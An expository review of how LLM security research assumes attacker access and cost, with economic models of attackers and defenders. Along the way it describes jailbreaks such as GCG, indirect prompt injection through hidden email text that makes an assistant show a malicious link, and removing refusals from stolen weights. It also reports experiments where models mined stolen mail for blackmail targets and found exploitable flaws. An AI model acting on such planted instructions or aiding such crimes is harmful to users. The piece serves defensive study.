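# Attacker Cost Assumptions in Language Model Security Research

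## What a threat model says about the attacker

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies increasingly let these models read email, browse the web and run code. Security researchers study how someone could make a model misbehave, copy it or extract secrets from it, and how a developer could prevent that. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,000 papers in the wider field, adversarial machine learning, between 2021 and July 2024. Every attack in this literature rests on assumptions about the attacker's access, money, time and skill, and these assumptions vary a great deal.

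Attacks that get a chatbot to answer a question its developer trained it to refuse can take very different amounts of work. One well-known attack, GCG, needs the model's gradients, which are numbers computed from inside the model that show how a small change in the input would shift the output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries, to build a string of only 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A user can instead type a pretext into a chat window, such as claiming to be a novelist who needs the details for a plot. This takes a few minutes and no code.

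Two attacks can do the same harm if they work but depend on very different attackers, and a developer with a limited budget can't treat them as equally urgent. Developers therefore need to know which of these assumed attackers exist outside the laboratory, what an attack costs them, and whether defenders are paying to stop the right ones.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what they can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence because a security claim has to be falsifiable. Nobody can test a claim that a model is robust unless it specifies the attacker, since no defence works against an attacker who can rewrite the model's internal values.

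The usual breakdown has four parts, which *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, sets out formally. The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, such as a harmful answer, a stolen record or a service outage. Knowledge, written θ, covers the training data, the features of the input that the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters; an attacker may know all of these or only guess at them. Capability is the set Φ of changes that the attacker can make to inputs or training data. The strategy then follows from the other three:

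$$D^{*} \in \arg\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} A(D', \theta)$$

The attacker starts from some material D, considers every altered version D′ they can produce, and picks the one that scores highest on their goal A, given what they know.

This formula has no term for the attacker's cost. It ranks strategies by their effect alone, whether they take ten minutes or occupy a team for ten months, unless whoever writes the threat model builds a limit on effort into Φ. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that every threat model must include what the attack costs the attacker and what the defence costs the defender.

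### What the attacker can reach

Papers commonly describe an attacker's access as white-box or black-box. White-box attackers can read the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make it work) and its gradients, while black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs. But Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers disagree on whether a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and they quote one that gives its black-box attacker "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in the same sentence. A black-box attacker can still know something about the training data. As *Wild Patterns* points out, anyone who attacks a program for recognising animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals.

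A finer scale of access levels is more useful. (An API is an interface through which other programs, rather than people, use the model.)

| Access level | What the attacker can do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type messages and read replies | A free or cheap account |
| Paid API | Send queries in bulk and adjust some settings | A means of payment, sometimes identity checks |
| Planted content | Put text where a model will read it for somebody else | A web page, email or shared document |
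| Token probabilities | See how likely each possible next token was | An API that returns them |
| Fine-tuning service | Train a hosted model further on chosen examples | A provider that sells the service |
| Training data | Add or alter material that a developer will train on | Control of a source that the developer collects from |
| Weights | Read, run and alter the model with no provider watching | A published model, or theft |

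The rows run roughly from common to rare, but an attacker can have the access in one row without having the access in the rows above it. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never chat with the model. NIST describes a fairly ordinary way to reach training data: some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains behind them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has the access in the bottom row. Some systems give an attacker less access than a chat window does. A spammer on a social network, for example, can't see the filter and may learn what it decided late or never.

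Most published jailbreaks are near the top of the table. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 34 methods. Six need access to the model's weights, while the other 28 work through queries. Three of those 28 also use a stand-in model that the attacker runs separately.

Providers also change which services they offer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a May 7, 2026 notice about its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the terms, which let existing active customers run training jobs through January 6, 2027, after which nobody can start new ones. Attacks that assume access to self-serve fine-tuning will then have one fewer target.

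### The main families of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer tried to block through training or filters. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak, in which the user works against the developer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider turns the system against its user. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scammer whose email contains hidden text that makes the victim's email assistant display a malicious link. NIST explains that models are vulnerable to this because they receive data and instructions through the same channel.

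Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger phrase appears. Model extraction uses queries to work out a model's parameters, design or behaviour. Distillation, a related technique, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, so it counts as an attack only when the stronger model's owner hasn't agreed. Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce text it learned from, including private records. Weight theft means copying the model's files from the machines that hold them. It is closer to ordinary computer intrusion than to prompting a model, and the thief can then train away the model's refusals.

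### What an attack uses up

Attacker cost covers the money, compute, queries, accounts, working time and expertise an attack requires, as well as the risk of getting caught. Researchers tend to count whichever part is easiest to measure. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures compute in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). In one attack it studies, a second language model rewrites the jailbreak after each attempt. This adds 2NL FLOP per attempt, where N is the second model's parameter count and L is the number of tokens it processes. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a thousand tokens, that is 14 trillion FLOP, which a current data-centre chip can perform in well under a second.

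*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) does nearly the reverse. Its threat model limits the number of queries and distinct prompts and specifies what the interface reveals. It does not count computation on the attacker's own machines, including training the copied model. Each choice suits its own question, but there is no rate for converting one cost measure into the other, and neither includes human labor. Apruzzese and colleagues note that papers that do measure cost often overlook human time and expertise. They suggest estimating how long it takes to write an attack's code, but admit that this is an imperfect measure.

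The need for accounts shows why the components of an attacker's cost don't add up to one number. Suppose an attack costs a fraction of a cent per query, but the provider bans each account after a few tries, so the attacker needs 300 of them. This is a nuisance on a chat service that asks only for an email address, but elsewhere it may be the whole cost. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* page says that some models and features require business or identity checks, and for its vetted cybersecurity programme OpenAI lists hardware security keys among the requirements for individuals. When the company was preparing its identity checks in 2025, Singh reported in *Business Standard* that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, 300 verified accounts would take about 75 people's documents and a year of waiting. A lone researcher couldn't manage that, but a fraud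 ring with a stock of stolen identities might have little difficulty.

The opposite case is an attack that is free to run and hard to invent. A hand-written conversation costs next to nothing to send, but if only a few dozen people could have come up with it, the scarce input is one of those people, and a bigger cloud budget won't produce another. (Once that person publishes it, the next user pays nothing for the expertise, so the cost also depends on the date.)

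*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that attackers with full access to deployed systems seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. A limit on failed attempts can therefore stop an attacker with complete knowledge. It seems more sensible to list each attacker's resources separately and ask which would run out first.

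### Who is attacking

Five rough types cover most attackers, including hobbyists, profit-seeking criminals and ideological groups. A hobbyist attacks out of curiosity or for recognition, with free evenings, one or two accounts and almost no budget, though some hobbyists are very skilled. A profit-seeking criminal continues only while the attack makes money, and may find accounts cheap but skilled labour expensive. An ideological group wants to advance a cause or do damage, so it may accept losses and personal risks that would deter a criminal, but it often lacks expertise.

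A commercial rival has engineers, computing power and a plausible reason to buy a million queries, so distillation is its natural attack. But it is also a registered company with assets that a court can reach. A state can be patient and use specialists and spies, and it may try to steal the weights by recruiting an insider. It has little to fear from foreign police. Real attackers don't always fit one type, since states hire criminals and anyone can end up using a hobbyist's jailbreak.

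### The worst case and the likely case

Many researchers hold that a defender should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence. The principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't infer it from queries, but the defender can't count on hiding the design. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that once the secrecy fails, the whole system's robustness is at risk. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker, who knows everything about it, also withstands less informed attackers with the same powers, but passing a test against a weak attacker doesn't show that it would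 withstand a strong one.

Weak tests also make defences look stronger than they are. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion tries has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials. An attacker, however, searches for that one failure. Nasr and colleagues complain that developers of defences for language models test them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic attack programs on small computing budgets, neither of which adapts to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their own attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't have the kind of security that a good cipher has. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust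 than one that takes one second.

None of this requires an all-powerful attacker. Carlini and colleagues themselves insist on reasonable limits, since otherwise no defence could ever pass.

Practitioners object that attackers have finite budgets and easier routes. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who attack Microsoft's products to find weaknesses, note that gradient attacks are expensive and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. An attacker can also bypass the model, since it is only one component of a product. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to raise the cost of an attack above its value to the attacker, ideally far above. Evtimov and colleagues call this raising the work factor, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles of computer security.

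Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenders also have to watch their spending, and that a countermeasure against a damaging but improbable attack can be a poor use of money. They cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone should prioritise such attacks when so many more common ones already get past detection. They add that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and likewise concluded that research is often too generous in what it assumes about the attacker, although all six attacks they examined remained relevant in practice.

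The two camps partly agree. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, and Nasr and colleagues would like someone to find out how few resources attacks as strong as theirs need. They disagree mainly about whether a defense that slows an attack tenfold is progress. On the worst-case view it isn't, while on the work-factor view it is if the attack now takes more effort than the attacker is willing to spend. An attacker surely wouldn't give up because an attack took ten seconds instead of one, but might if it took ten weeks instead of one.

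Companies and researchers also need information from each other. A company that estimates its defence would cost $10,000 to break has measured only the cost of the best attack anyone tried, so a weak test makes the defence look more expensive to beat than it is. A researcher who wants to set "reasonable" limits on the attacker has to learn what resources attackers actually have, which Kerckhoffs' principle doesn't specify. Even then, whether a given cost deters an attacker depends on what they stand to gain.

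## Economic models of attackers

Economists of computer security were studying what attackers stand to gain long before anyone attacked a chatbot. Their work concerned spammers and password thieves, and they wanted to explain why most careless users come to no harm, given that most people are careless online. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) compares a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts with estimates that hijackers reach fewer than 5% of users in a year. If attackers sought out everyone's weakest point, far more accounts would be hijacked.

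### Herley's argument from scale

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* argues that blocking every possible attack is sufficient to keep any user safe but can't be necessary for all users. In the textbook model, Alice has something to protect and Mallory has Q ways of attacking it. If Mallory will keep trying until something works, Alice has to block all Q. This is true for one Alice facing one determined Mallory, but there are too few attackers for every user to be in that position. Herley counted two billion internet users and assumed a generous two million criminals, which leaves a thousand users for each criminal.

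If every defence were necessary, a user who blocked every attack but one would gain nothing, and nobody could justify spending more on one threat than on another.

For criminals who want money, Herley drops the assumption of unlimited determination and puts a condition on their accounts instead:

$$E[G] - C > 0$$

Here E[G] is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks, and C is the total cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Herley argues that C matters, though people often treat it as negligible. If attacks were free, criminals would attack every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

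Turning access into cash is also difficult. Banks can reverse most transfers once they notice a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form that the bank can't recall. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Thieves can't recruit mules in bulk the way they collect passwords, and Herley thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the money they give access to. He also cites a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

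Attacks differ in how their costs grow. Write C(N) for the cost of attacking N people. Herley calls an attack scalable when

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

so that doubling the audience adds little to the bill. Mass phishing and viruses pass this test. Anything that needs work on each victim fails it, including a scam email that somebody has researched and written for one reader. Most types of attack are non-scalable, even though most of the attacks that people see are scalable ones. Scale has a drawback for the attacker too, since a campaign that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals.

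*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on an earlier paper by Herley, compares the economics of targeted attacks and spam. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people. She has to make roughly 900,000 times as much per target as the spammer to do equally well. Herley's paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that a targeted attacker needs victims whose value is visible from outside, in a population where a few people are worth a lot and most are worth little.

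### Choosing whom to attack

An attacker who can't reach everyone has to guess who will pay off. Let d be the density of viable targets, meaning the fraction of the population who would fall for the attack and yield more than it costs. The attacker looks at whatever is visible, such as addresses and occupations, and picks some people. They pick a share tp of the viable targets (the true positive rate) and a share fp of everyone else (the false positive rate). In a population of N, that comes to d·tp·N worthwhile attacks and about fp·N wasted ones. If the attacker loses money unless at least a fraction T of attacks succeed, then for small d Herley gets

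$$\frac{tp}{fp} \ge \frac{T}{d}$$

If one person in 10,000 is viable (d) and the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks (T), then T/d is 500. The attacker must therefore find visible features that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. Herley puts the same ratio for mammograms at about 14.5, after decades of research and millions of examples. An attacker can usually raise the ratio by being more selective, but then they miss most of the viable targets. With Herley's illustrative classifier, an attacker who needs one success in ten, in a population where one person in 100,000 is viable, attacks fewer than 1% of the viable targets. Learning what victims look like also requires a large collection of past victims, which is a problem for new attackers.

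The published version of the paper, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, turns this into advice on spending. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, but defenders could consider neglecting non-scalable attacks whose good targets are rare, hard to tell apart from other people, or hard to turn into money. Reading a stranger's screen from nearby is one example. Herley guesses that perhaps one screen in 100,000 is worth the trouble, so an attacker who needs one success in 20 would have to pick targets 5,000 times better than chance, which he implies few criminals could do. He also proposes defences that make attacks less profitable, such as a small charge per message or fake bank accounts that waste criminals' effort. He accepts that defenders will misjudge some attacks, and recommends adding protection wherever criminals are clearly making money.

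### Why the careless escape

An attacker who is after one particular person picks whichever attack has the best chance of success for its cost, which is that person's weakest link. Florêncio and Herley show that a mass attacker chooses differently. To profit from using attack k on N people, the attacker needs

$$(1 - P)\sum_{i} p_i(k)\,G_i > C(N,k)$$

where p_i(k) is the chance that user i falls for the attack, G_i is what that user is worth, and P is the chance that a service provider, such as a bank, stops the fraud anyway. Each p_i drops as user i takes more care. The sum runs over everyone, so the attacker faces the whole population's effort. When enough people take a precaution the attack loses money and criminals abandon it, and the people who never took the precaution escape as well.

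One example is a user who has $100 in the bank and a dog's name for a password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one account per million people. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same account and split the money. This makes the expected return a hundred million times smaller than it looked with one victim and one thief. *Small World* shows more generally that several attackers together always extract less than one attacker would alone, and that the loss grows as victims get rarer.

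This protection relies on people being different, so it carries over rather poorly to language models, where millions of customers share the same weights and filters. A hidden instruction that gets past one person's email assistant will probably get past the next person's, and other users' good habits do less to lower the attacker's average. Security therefore depends more on P, the checks the provider runs behind the scenes. Florêncio and Herley suspected that P was already the best investment for banks, because it protects careful and careless customers alike.

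### The work-averse attacker

The models so far treat an attack as either profitable or not. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) also considers timing. It tries to explain why web criminals stick to about 100 of the 50,000 software vulnerabilities in public databases, while security standards require companies to fix every severe one.

Their attacker pays a large one-off cost to build an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and then very little to keep using it. Of N machines, a fraction θ have the vulnerability, and their owners install patches at rate λ. After time t, the number still open to attack is

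$$N(t) = N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

Allodi and colleagues cite research in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If it took exactly six months, the number of vulnerable systems would halve about every 55 days.

The attacker has to decide when to pay for a new exploit. Paying early is wasteful while the old one still earns, because many of the machines that the new exploit would open are ones that the attacker can already get into. The best moment works out as

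$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta\,N\right)$$

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, δ is the attacker's discount rate (how strongly they prefer money now to money later) and Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would open. An expensive exploit lengthens the wait, while higher revenue or a bigger supply of new machines shortens it. Two vulnerabilities in the same version of a program expose the same machines, so Δθ is zero and a second exploit is hardly worth building. With ordinary discount rates, the wait should be at least 100 to 400 days.

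A work-averse attacker should mostly repeat the same exploit, sometimes move on to a different version of the targeted program, and almost never build a second exploit for the same version. Allodi and colleagues tested this with records that the antivirus company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers, over periods of up to three years. Each of the data set's about 2.3 million observations pairs one attack with a later one on similar machines.

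As predicted, repeated use of the same exploit dominated for every kind of software. About 20% of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Results for server software were less clear. Internet Explorer broke the predicted order, but only because of one pair of vulnerabilities whose exploit code was almost identical. The model allows for a second exploit when it takes almost no work to build, as it did here.

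The data are consistent with the model but don't prove it. The main regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues concede that a shortage of people who can write exploits, or difficulty in finding suppliers, could produce a similar pattern. The records come from one company's customers and date from 2013 or earlier. By design, the model excludes targeted attackers, who study one victim and build tools to suit. They account for a small fraction of attacks, but not necessarily a small fraction of the damage.

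For language models, the decay rate λ depends heavily on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can change the filter for every customer in an afternoon, so the pool of victims for a given attack may vanish instead of shrinking slowly. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can make them install a fix, so λ may be close to zero.

### A campaign with invented numbers

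A small example shows how sensitive these conditions are. All the numbers in it are invented. A criminal sends out emails containing hidden instructions for the AI assistants that read them. Setting up the campaign costs $2,000 and each target costs another $0.01. The attack works on one target in 10,000, and each success brings in $150 after the cost of collecting the money. For N targets,

$$\text{profit} = N\left(\frac{150}{10{,}000} - 0.01\right) - 2{,}000 = 0.005\,N - 2{,}000$$

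The criminal earns 1.5 cents per target and spends one, so the campaign breaks even at 400,000 targets. At a million it makes $3,000.

Now the email provider adds a filter that stops half of the successes. Each target still costs one cent but brings in only 0.75 cents, so the criminal loses a quarter of a cent on every email and the campaign is unprofitable at any scale. Even a filter that stopped only a third of the successes would make the campaign unprofitable. One target in 15,000 would still succumb, which earns exactly one cent per target, so the criminal would never recover the $2,000.

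By contrast, a defence that doubles the setup cost to $4,000 moves the break-even point to 800,000 targets, so a criminal with a long enough mailing list can still profit. Against mass attackers with thin margins, a modest defence that applies to every target can therefore do more than an impressive one that the attacker has to beat only once. But thin margins are also sensitive to the attacker's savings. If the criminal halves the cost of sending, the campaign becomes profitable again beyond 800,000 targets, even with the filter in place.

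The example also shows that scalability is a matter of degree. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 targets raises the total cost from $2,200 to $2,400, but going from 20 million to 40 million nearly doubles it. This is why Herley favors small per-message charges, which stop a campaign from being scalable once it is big enough.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

States and ideological groups don't have to satisfy E[G] > C. They try to do as much as they can within a budget. Suppose a group seeking disruption spends $50,000 on the same invented campaign. Without the filter, it can afford 4.8 million targets and gets 480 successes. With the filter, it gets 240, and its cost per success rises from about $104 to about $208. The filter made the campaign unprofitable for the criminal, but this group may accept the higher cost.

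The economists acknowledge that the profit condition doesn't cover every attacker. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as persistent, well-resourced attackers. Herley leaves open the question of which targets are most at risk from people who don't want money. The the condition could be extended by assigning a monetary value to disruption or prestige, and Allodi and colleagues do include standing on hacker forums in their attacker's revenue. But unless researchers can measure that value separately, the condition no longer rules anything out, because any attack looks rational if the attacker wanted it enough.

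### The next best option

Another part of the economics still applies to attackers who aren't seeking profit. Florêncio and Herley point out that a workable attack can go unused because every attacker has a better option. For example, researchers found a way to use European payment cards without knowing the PIN, but criminals had little use for it while European shops also accepted American cards that lacked PIN protection.

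The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what anyone will pay to break a language model. Suppose a protected model would be worth V₁ to an attacker and would cost c₁ to break. The attacker's best alternative is worth V₀ and costs c₀. It might be a weaker model with downloadable weights, or a hired expert, or plain phishing. The attacker goes after the protected model only if V₁ − c₁ is larger than V₀ − c₀, which rearranges to

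$$c_1 < (V_1 - V_0) + c_0$$

A rational attacker will spend no more to break a model than the value of its advantage over the next best option, including any savings from not using that option.

Suppose a criminal would get $5,000 of use out of the protected model and $4,200 out of a free one that costs $100 to set up. They will pay at most $900 for a jailbreak. If the developer has already raised the price of a jailbreak to $1,000, the criminal will use the free model instead, and spending more to raise the price to $100,000 has no further effect on them. The developer also hasn't prevented much harm, since the criminal still gets $4,200 of use from the free model.

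Strong protection is therefore worth most for abilities that have no close substitute, where V₀ is near zero and an attacker might pay almost the full value. The ceiling can also drop without any action by the developer, as it does whenever open-weight models catch up. The rule applies to groups that want to do damage, because they too prefer the cheaper of two routes to the same result. It fails for attackers who don't know about the alternative, and for hobbyists who want to break this particular model because it is supposed to be hard.

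### When attention gets cheap

Many of the costs in these models are really the price of human attention. A targeted attacker spends an hour on each victim, an exploit needs an expert to write it, and somebody has to read what the thief has stolen. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could remove much of this cost. Here the model is the criminal's tool and not the thing under attack. They use a simple account of an attack's worth:

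$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit}) \times (\text{number affected}) - (\text{cost of finding and building the exploit})$$

Criminals have so far had to choose between attacking many people in the same crude way and spending months studying one target, such as a bank. Ransomware encrypts everyone's files because everyone wants their files back, even though most victims probably have something on their computer that they would pay more to protect. Software that can read and adapt might let criminals attack many people while tailoring the attack to each one.

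Several of the experiments test what a thief could do with stolen data. Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A commercial tool for spotting sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and just over 30% of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% wrong. The tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the tool's count fell to 21 passwords, while the language model's count changed by at most 6% in any language they tried.

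They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's mail and asked it to describe the people the employee was writing to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, an obvious target for blackmail. Processing everyone's mail this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. Employees averaged roughly 3,300 emails each, so a person reading one email per minute would need about 55 hours per employee, which would cost around $400 at the wage in Roitzsch's example.

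Other experiments test software that has too few users to attract attackers. Carlini and colleagues spent $270 running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious, which works out to $90 per serious flaw. To cover this, an attacker would have to make at least nine cents from every user of the affected extension, plus the cost of having someone weed out the false alarms. When the researchers reported the flaws, one developer fixed the problem and none of the others replied.

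The researchers also had models act inside accounts and servers that an attacker was assumed to have already broken into. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed an online bank's transfer form for about $3 in fees, though the real bank would have asked the customer for a second confirmation. The model also used the same instructions each time to alter the login code on five differently built web servers to capture passwords.

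One of their less successful experiments is the most interesting for Herley's target-selection condition. They had a model search a million random web images for sensitive financial documents. It flagged 210, of which 12 were real finds, a hit rate of better than one in 18 in a collection where confirmed finds made up about one image in 83,000. Herley had assumed that criminals could not sort targets this accurately. But he had also assumed that examining potential targets costs little compared with attacking them, and here the search was the expensive part. At about a cent per image, it cost around $10,000, or more than $800 per document found.

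A tailored attack by a language model still fails Herley's test for scalability because its computing cost grows with each victim. But language models lower the cost per victim, and once it falls below the expected gain per victim, the attack is profitable at any scale large enough to cover the setup cost, as in the email campaign. Similarly, Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost of a new exploit goes to zero, their work-averse attacker turns back into the all-powerful attacker who can use any vulnerability at any time.

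Carlini and colleagues thought in May 2025 that several of these attacks were still too expensive to be worth running, and that models were worse than human experts at finding flaws in well-defended software. They expected prices to fall, and noted that GPT-4o mini beat the original GPT-4 at spotting passwords for less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Models have since become cheaper and much better at finding flaws, so the 2025 figures are better read as upper limits on cost. Unreliable models are less of an obstacle for an attacker than for an honest business. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a vulnerability that did not exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

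Crime may not change as fast as the price of computing. *Economics*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, observes that patterns of cybercrime stayed remarkably stable through the 2010s, even though phones replaced laptops and servers moved to the cloud. Some bottlenecks are also outside the computer, since a criminal who uses a model to fill in a transfer form still needs a money mule. And if every criminal can run the same cheap search, many of them will find the same victims and have to share the proceeds.

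### A defender who moves first

All of these models treat the defences as fixed and let the attacker respond to them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) instead has the defender choose its defences in anticipation of the attacker's response. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move, and the other sees it and responds. Here a company that runs an AI system commits to a discovery rate m, at which it finds and fixes flaws before anyone exploits them, and a repair rate μ, at which it fixes flaws after someone has exploited them. The attacker then chooses a search effort a. Each unit of effort costs c_A and finds flaws at rate r, and a working exploit earns v per unit of time until the company repairs the flaw.

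The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m), and the exploit then lasts 1/μ on average. The expected payoff is

$$U(a) = \frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A\,a$$

Returns diminish as effort grows, so if the first bit of effort doesn't pay, none of it does. That first bit earns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c_A. The attacker therefore stays out exactly when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

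Deterrence depends on the product of a company's discovery and repair rates, so a company that repairs flaws twice as fast can deter the same attacker with half the discovery rate. If language models let attackers find flaws ten times as fast for the same money, the product must also be ten times as high to deter them.

Deterrence may not be worth its price. Write θ for vr/c_A, L for the company's loss per unit of time while an attacker is inside, m₀ for the discovery rate it already has, and κ and η for the cost of raising discovery and repair by one unit. If the company's existing rates don't already deter the attacker, Majumdar and Chavan prove that paying for full deterrence is the cheapest course exactly when

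$$\kappa \le \frac{L}{2\theta} \quad\text{or}\quad \eta \le \frac{L\,m_0^2}{2\theta^2}$$

Otherwise the company does better to accept some successful attacks. In the main illustration, θ is 4, L is 8 and both existing rates are 1. Deterrence is worth paying for if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. If κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6, the company should spend nothing extra, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Between these cases, the company spends money and still suffers attacks. For example, when κ is 1.5 and η is 2, the best plan leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance of success.

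When attacks get very cheap, the best plan shifts towards repair. In a second illustration, Majumdar and Chavan cut the attacker's costs to an eighth, and the company puts all its extra money into closing flaws faster. The attacker then controls its system for 0.30 units of time per opportunity, compared with 0.79 if the company can invest only in discovery. This result seems relevant to the falling prices that Carlini and colleagues describe, but Majumdar and Chavan made up the parameters and say they haven't calibrated any of them to real attacks.

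The model assumes that the attacker's only alternative is to do nothing and earn zero. By the substitute rule, a real attacker with a better option should give up sooner than the model predicts. If a state places a very high value v on access, θ rises so much that the company can't afford to deter it and can only limit how long it stays in. The model also assumes that the attacker knows the company's rates before choosing. Outsiders usually don't, so a company that overstated its rates might deter them for free.

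The assumption that fixes last is harder to accept. Elsewhere in the paper, Majumdar and Chavan prove that a company will eventually cover every attack on a finite list, provided that every round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding each remaining attack, every fix works and no later update undoes one. By their bound, covering a million attacks with 99% confidence would take about 1,840 rounds if each attack had a 1% chance of being found per round, and fewer if one fix dealt with a whole family of related attacks. But when a system accepts ever longer conversations, the list keeps growing. The company can then fix every attack eventually but always have some still unfixed. Further training can also weaken protection that a model already had.

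Majumdar and Chavan would like to extend the game to repeated rounds in which fixes sometimes fail and both sides learn. Even the simple version needs values of v, r and c_A for real attackers. Without these values, a company can tell whether each change raises or lowers the threshold, but can't calculate a budget from it.

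## Reviews of published attacks and surveys of practitioners

Economic models need figures for what attackers can do and what it costs them, and most published attacks assume these figures. Several groups have compared the assumptions with practice by reviewing the research literature, asking people who run machine-learning systems what outsiders can reach, and re-examining attacks that reportedly happened. Much of the current criticism that researchers study the wrong attackers goes back to Apruzzese and colleagues, whose paper appeared in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Their evidence predates the release and mostly concerns image recognition, spam, phishing and malware, so it may not hold for language models.

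### What 88 papers assumed

Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences to them, from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63% ran their experiments on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious reason to fool a detector. Only 20% tested a system in real use. In most of the others, the researchers attacked models they had built themselves.

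The review found that 27% of the papers never mention economics. The share that tried to measure some kind of cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years, but a "cost" could be a count of queries or a defence's loss of accuracy. Apruzzese and colleagues highlight three attack papers that calculated a cost in money. One fooled object detectors with projectors, some of which sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated that their model-stealing queries would cost a few dollars at commercial prices.

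They also warn that a paper can appear realistic by giving its attacker very little access, but then have the attacker do something elaborate when a real one with the same access would reach the same goal more simply.

Facebook's spam defences include much that a typical threat model leaves out. The first layer looks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, the third for unusual activity, and only the fourth examines the post's content. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. None of the 88 papers tested a real system that hides its decisions from the attacker in this way.

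### Phishing pages in real use

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports as of August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then went to a security company whose detector recognises phishing pages from their appearance, for example by checking logos and login forms.

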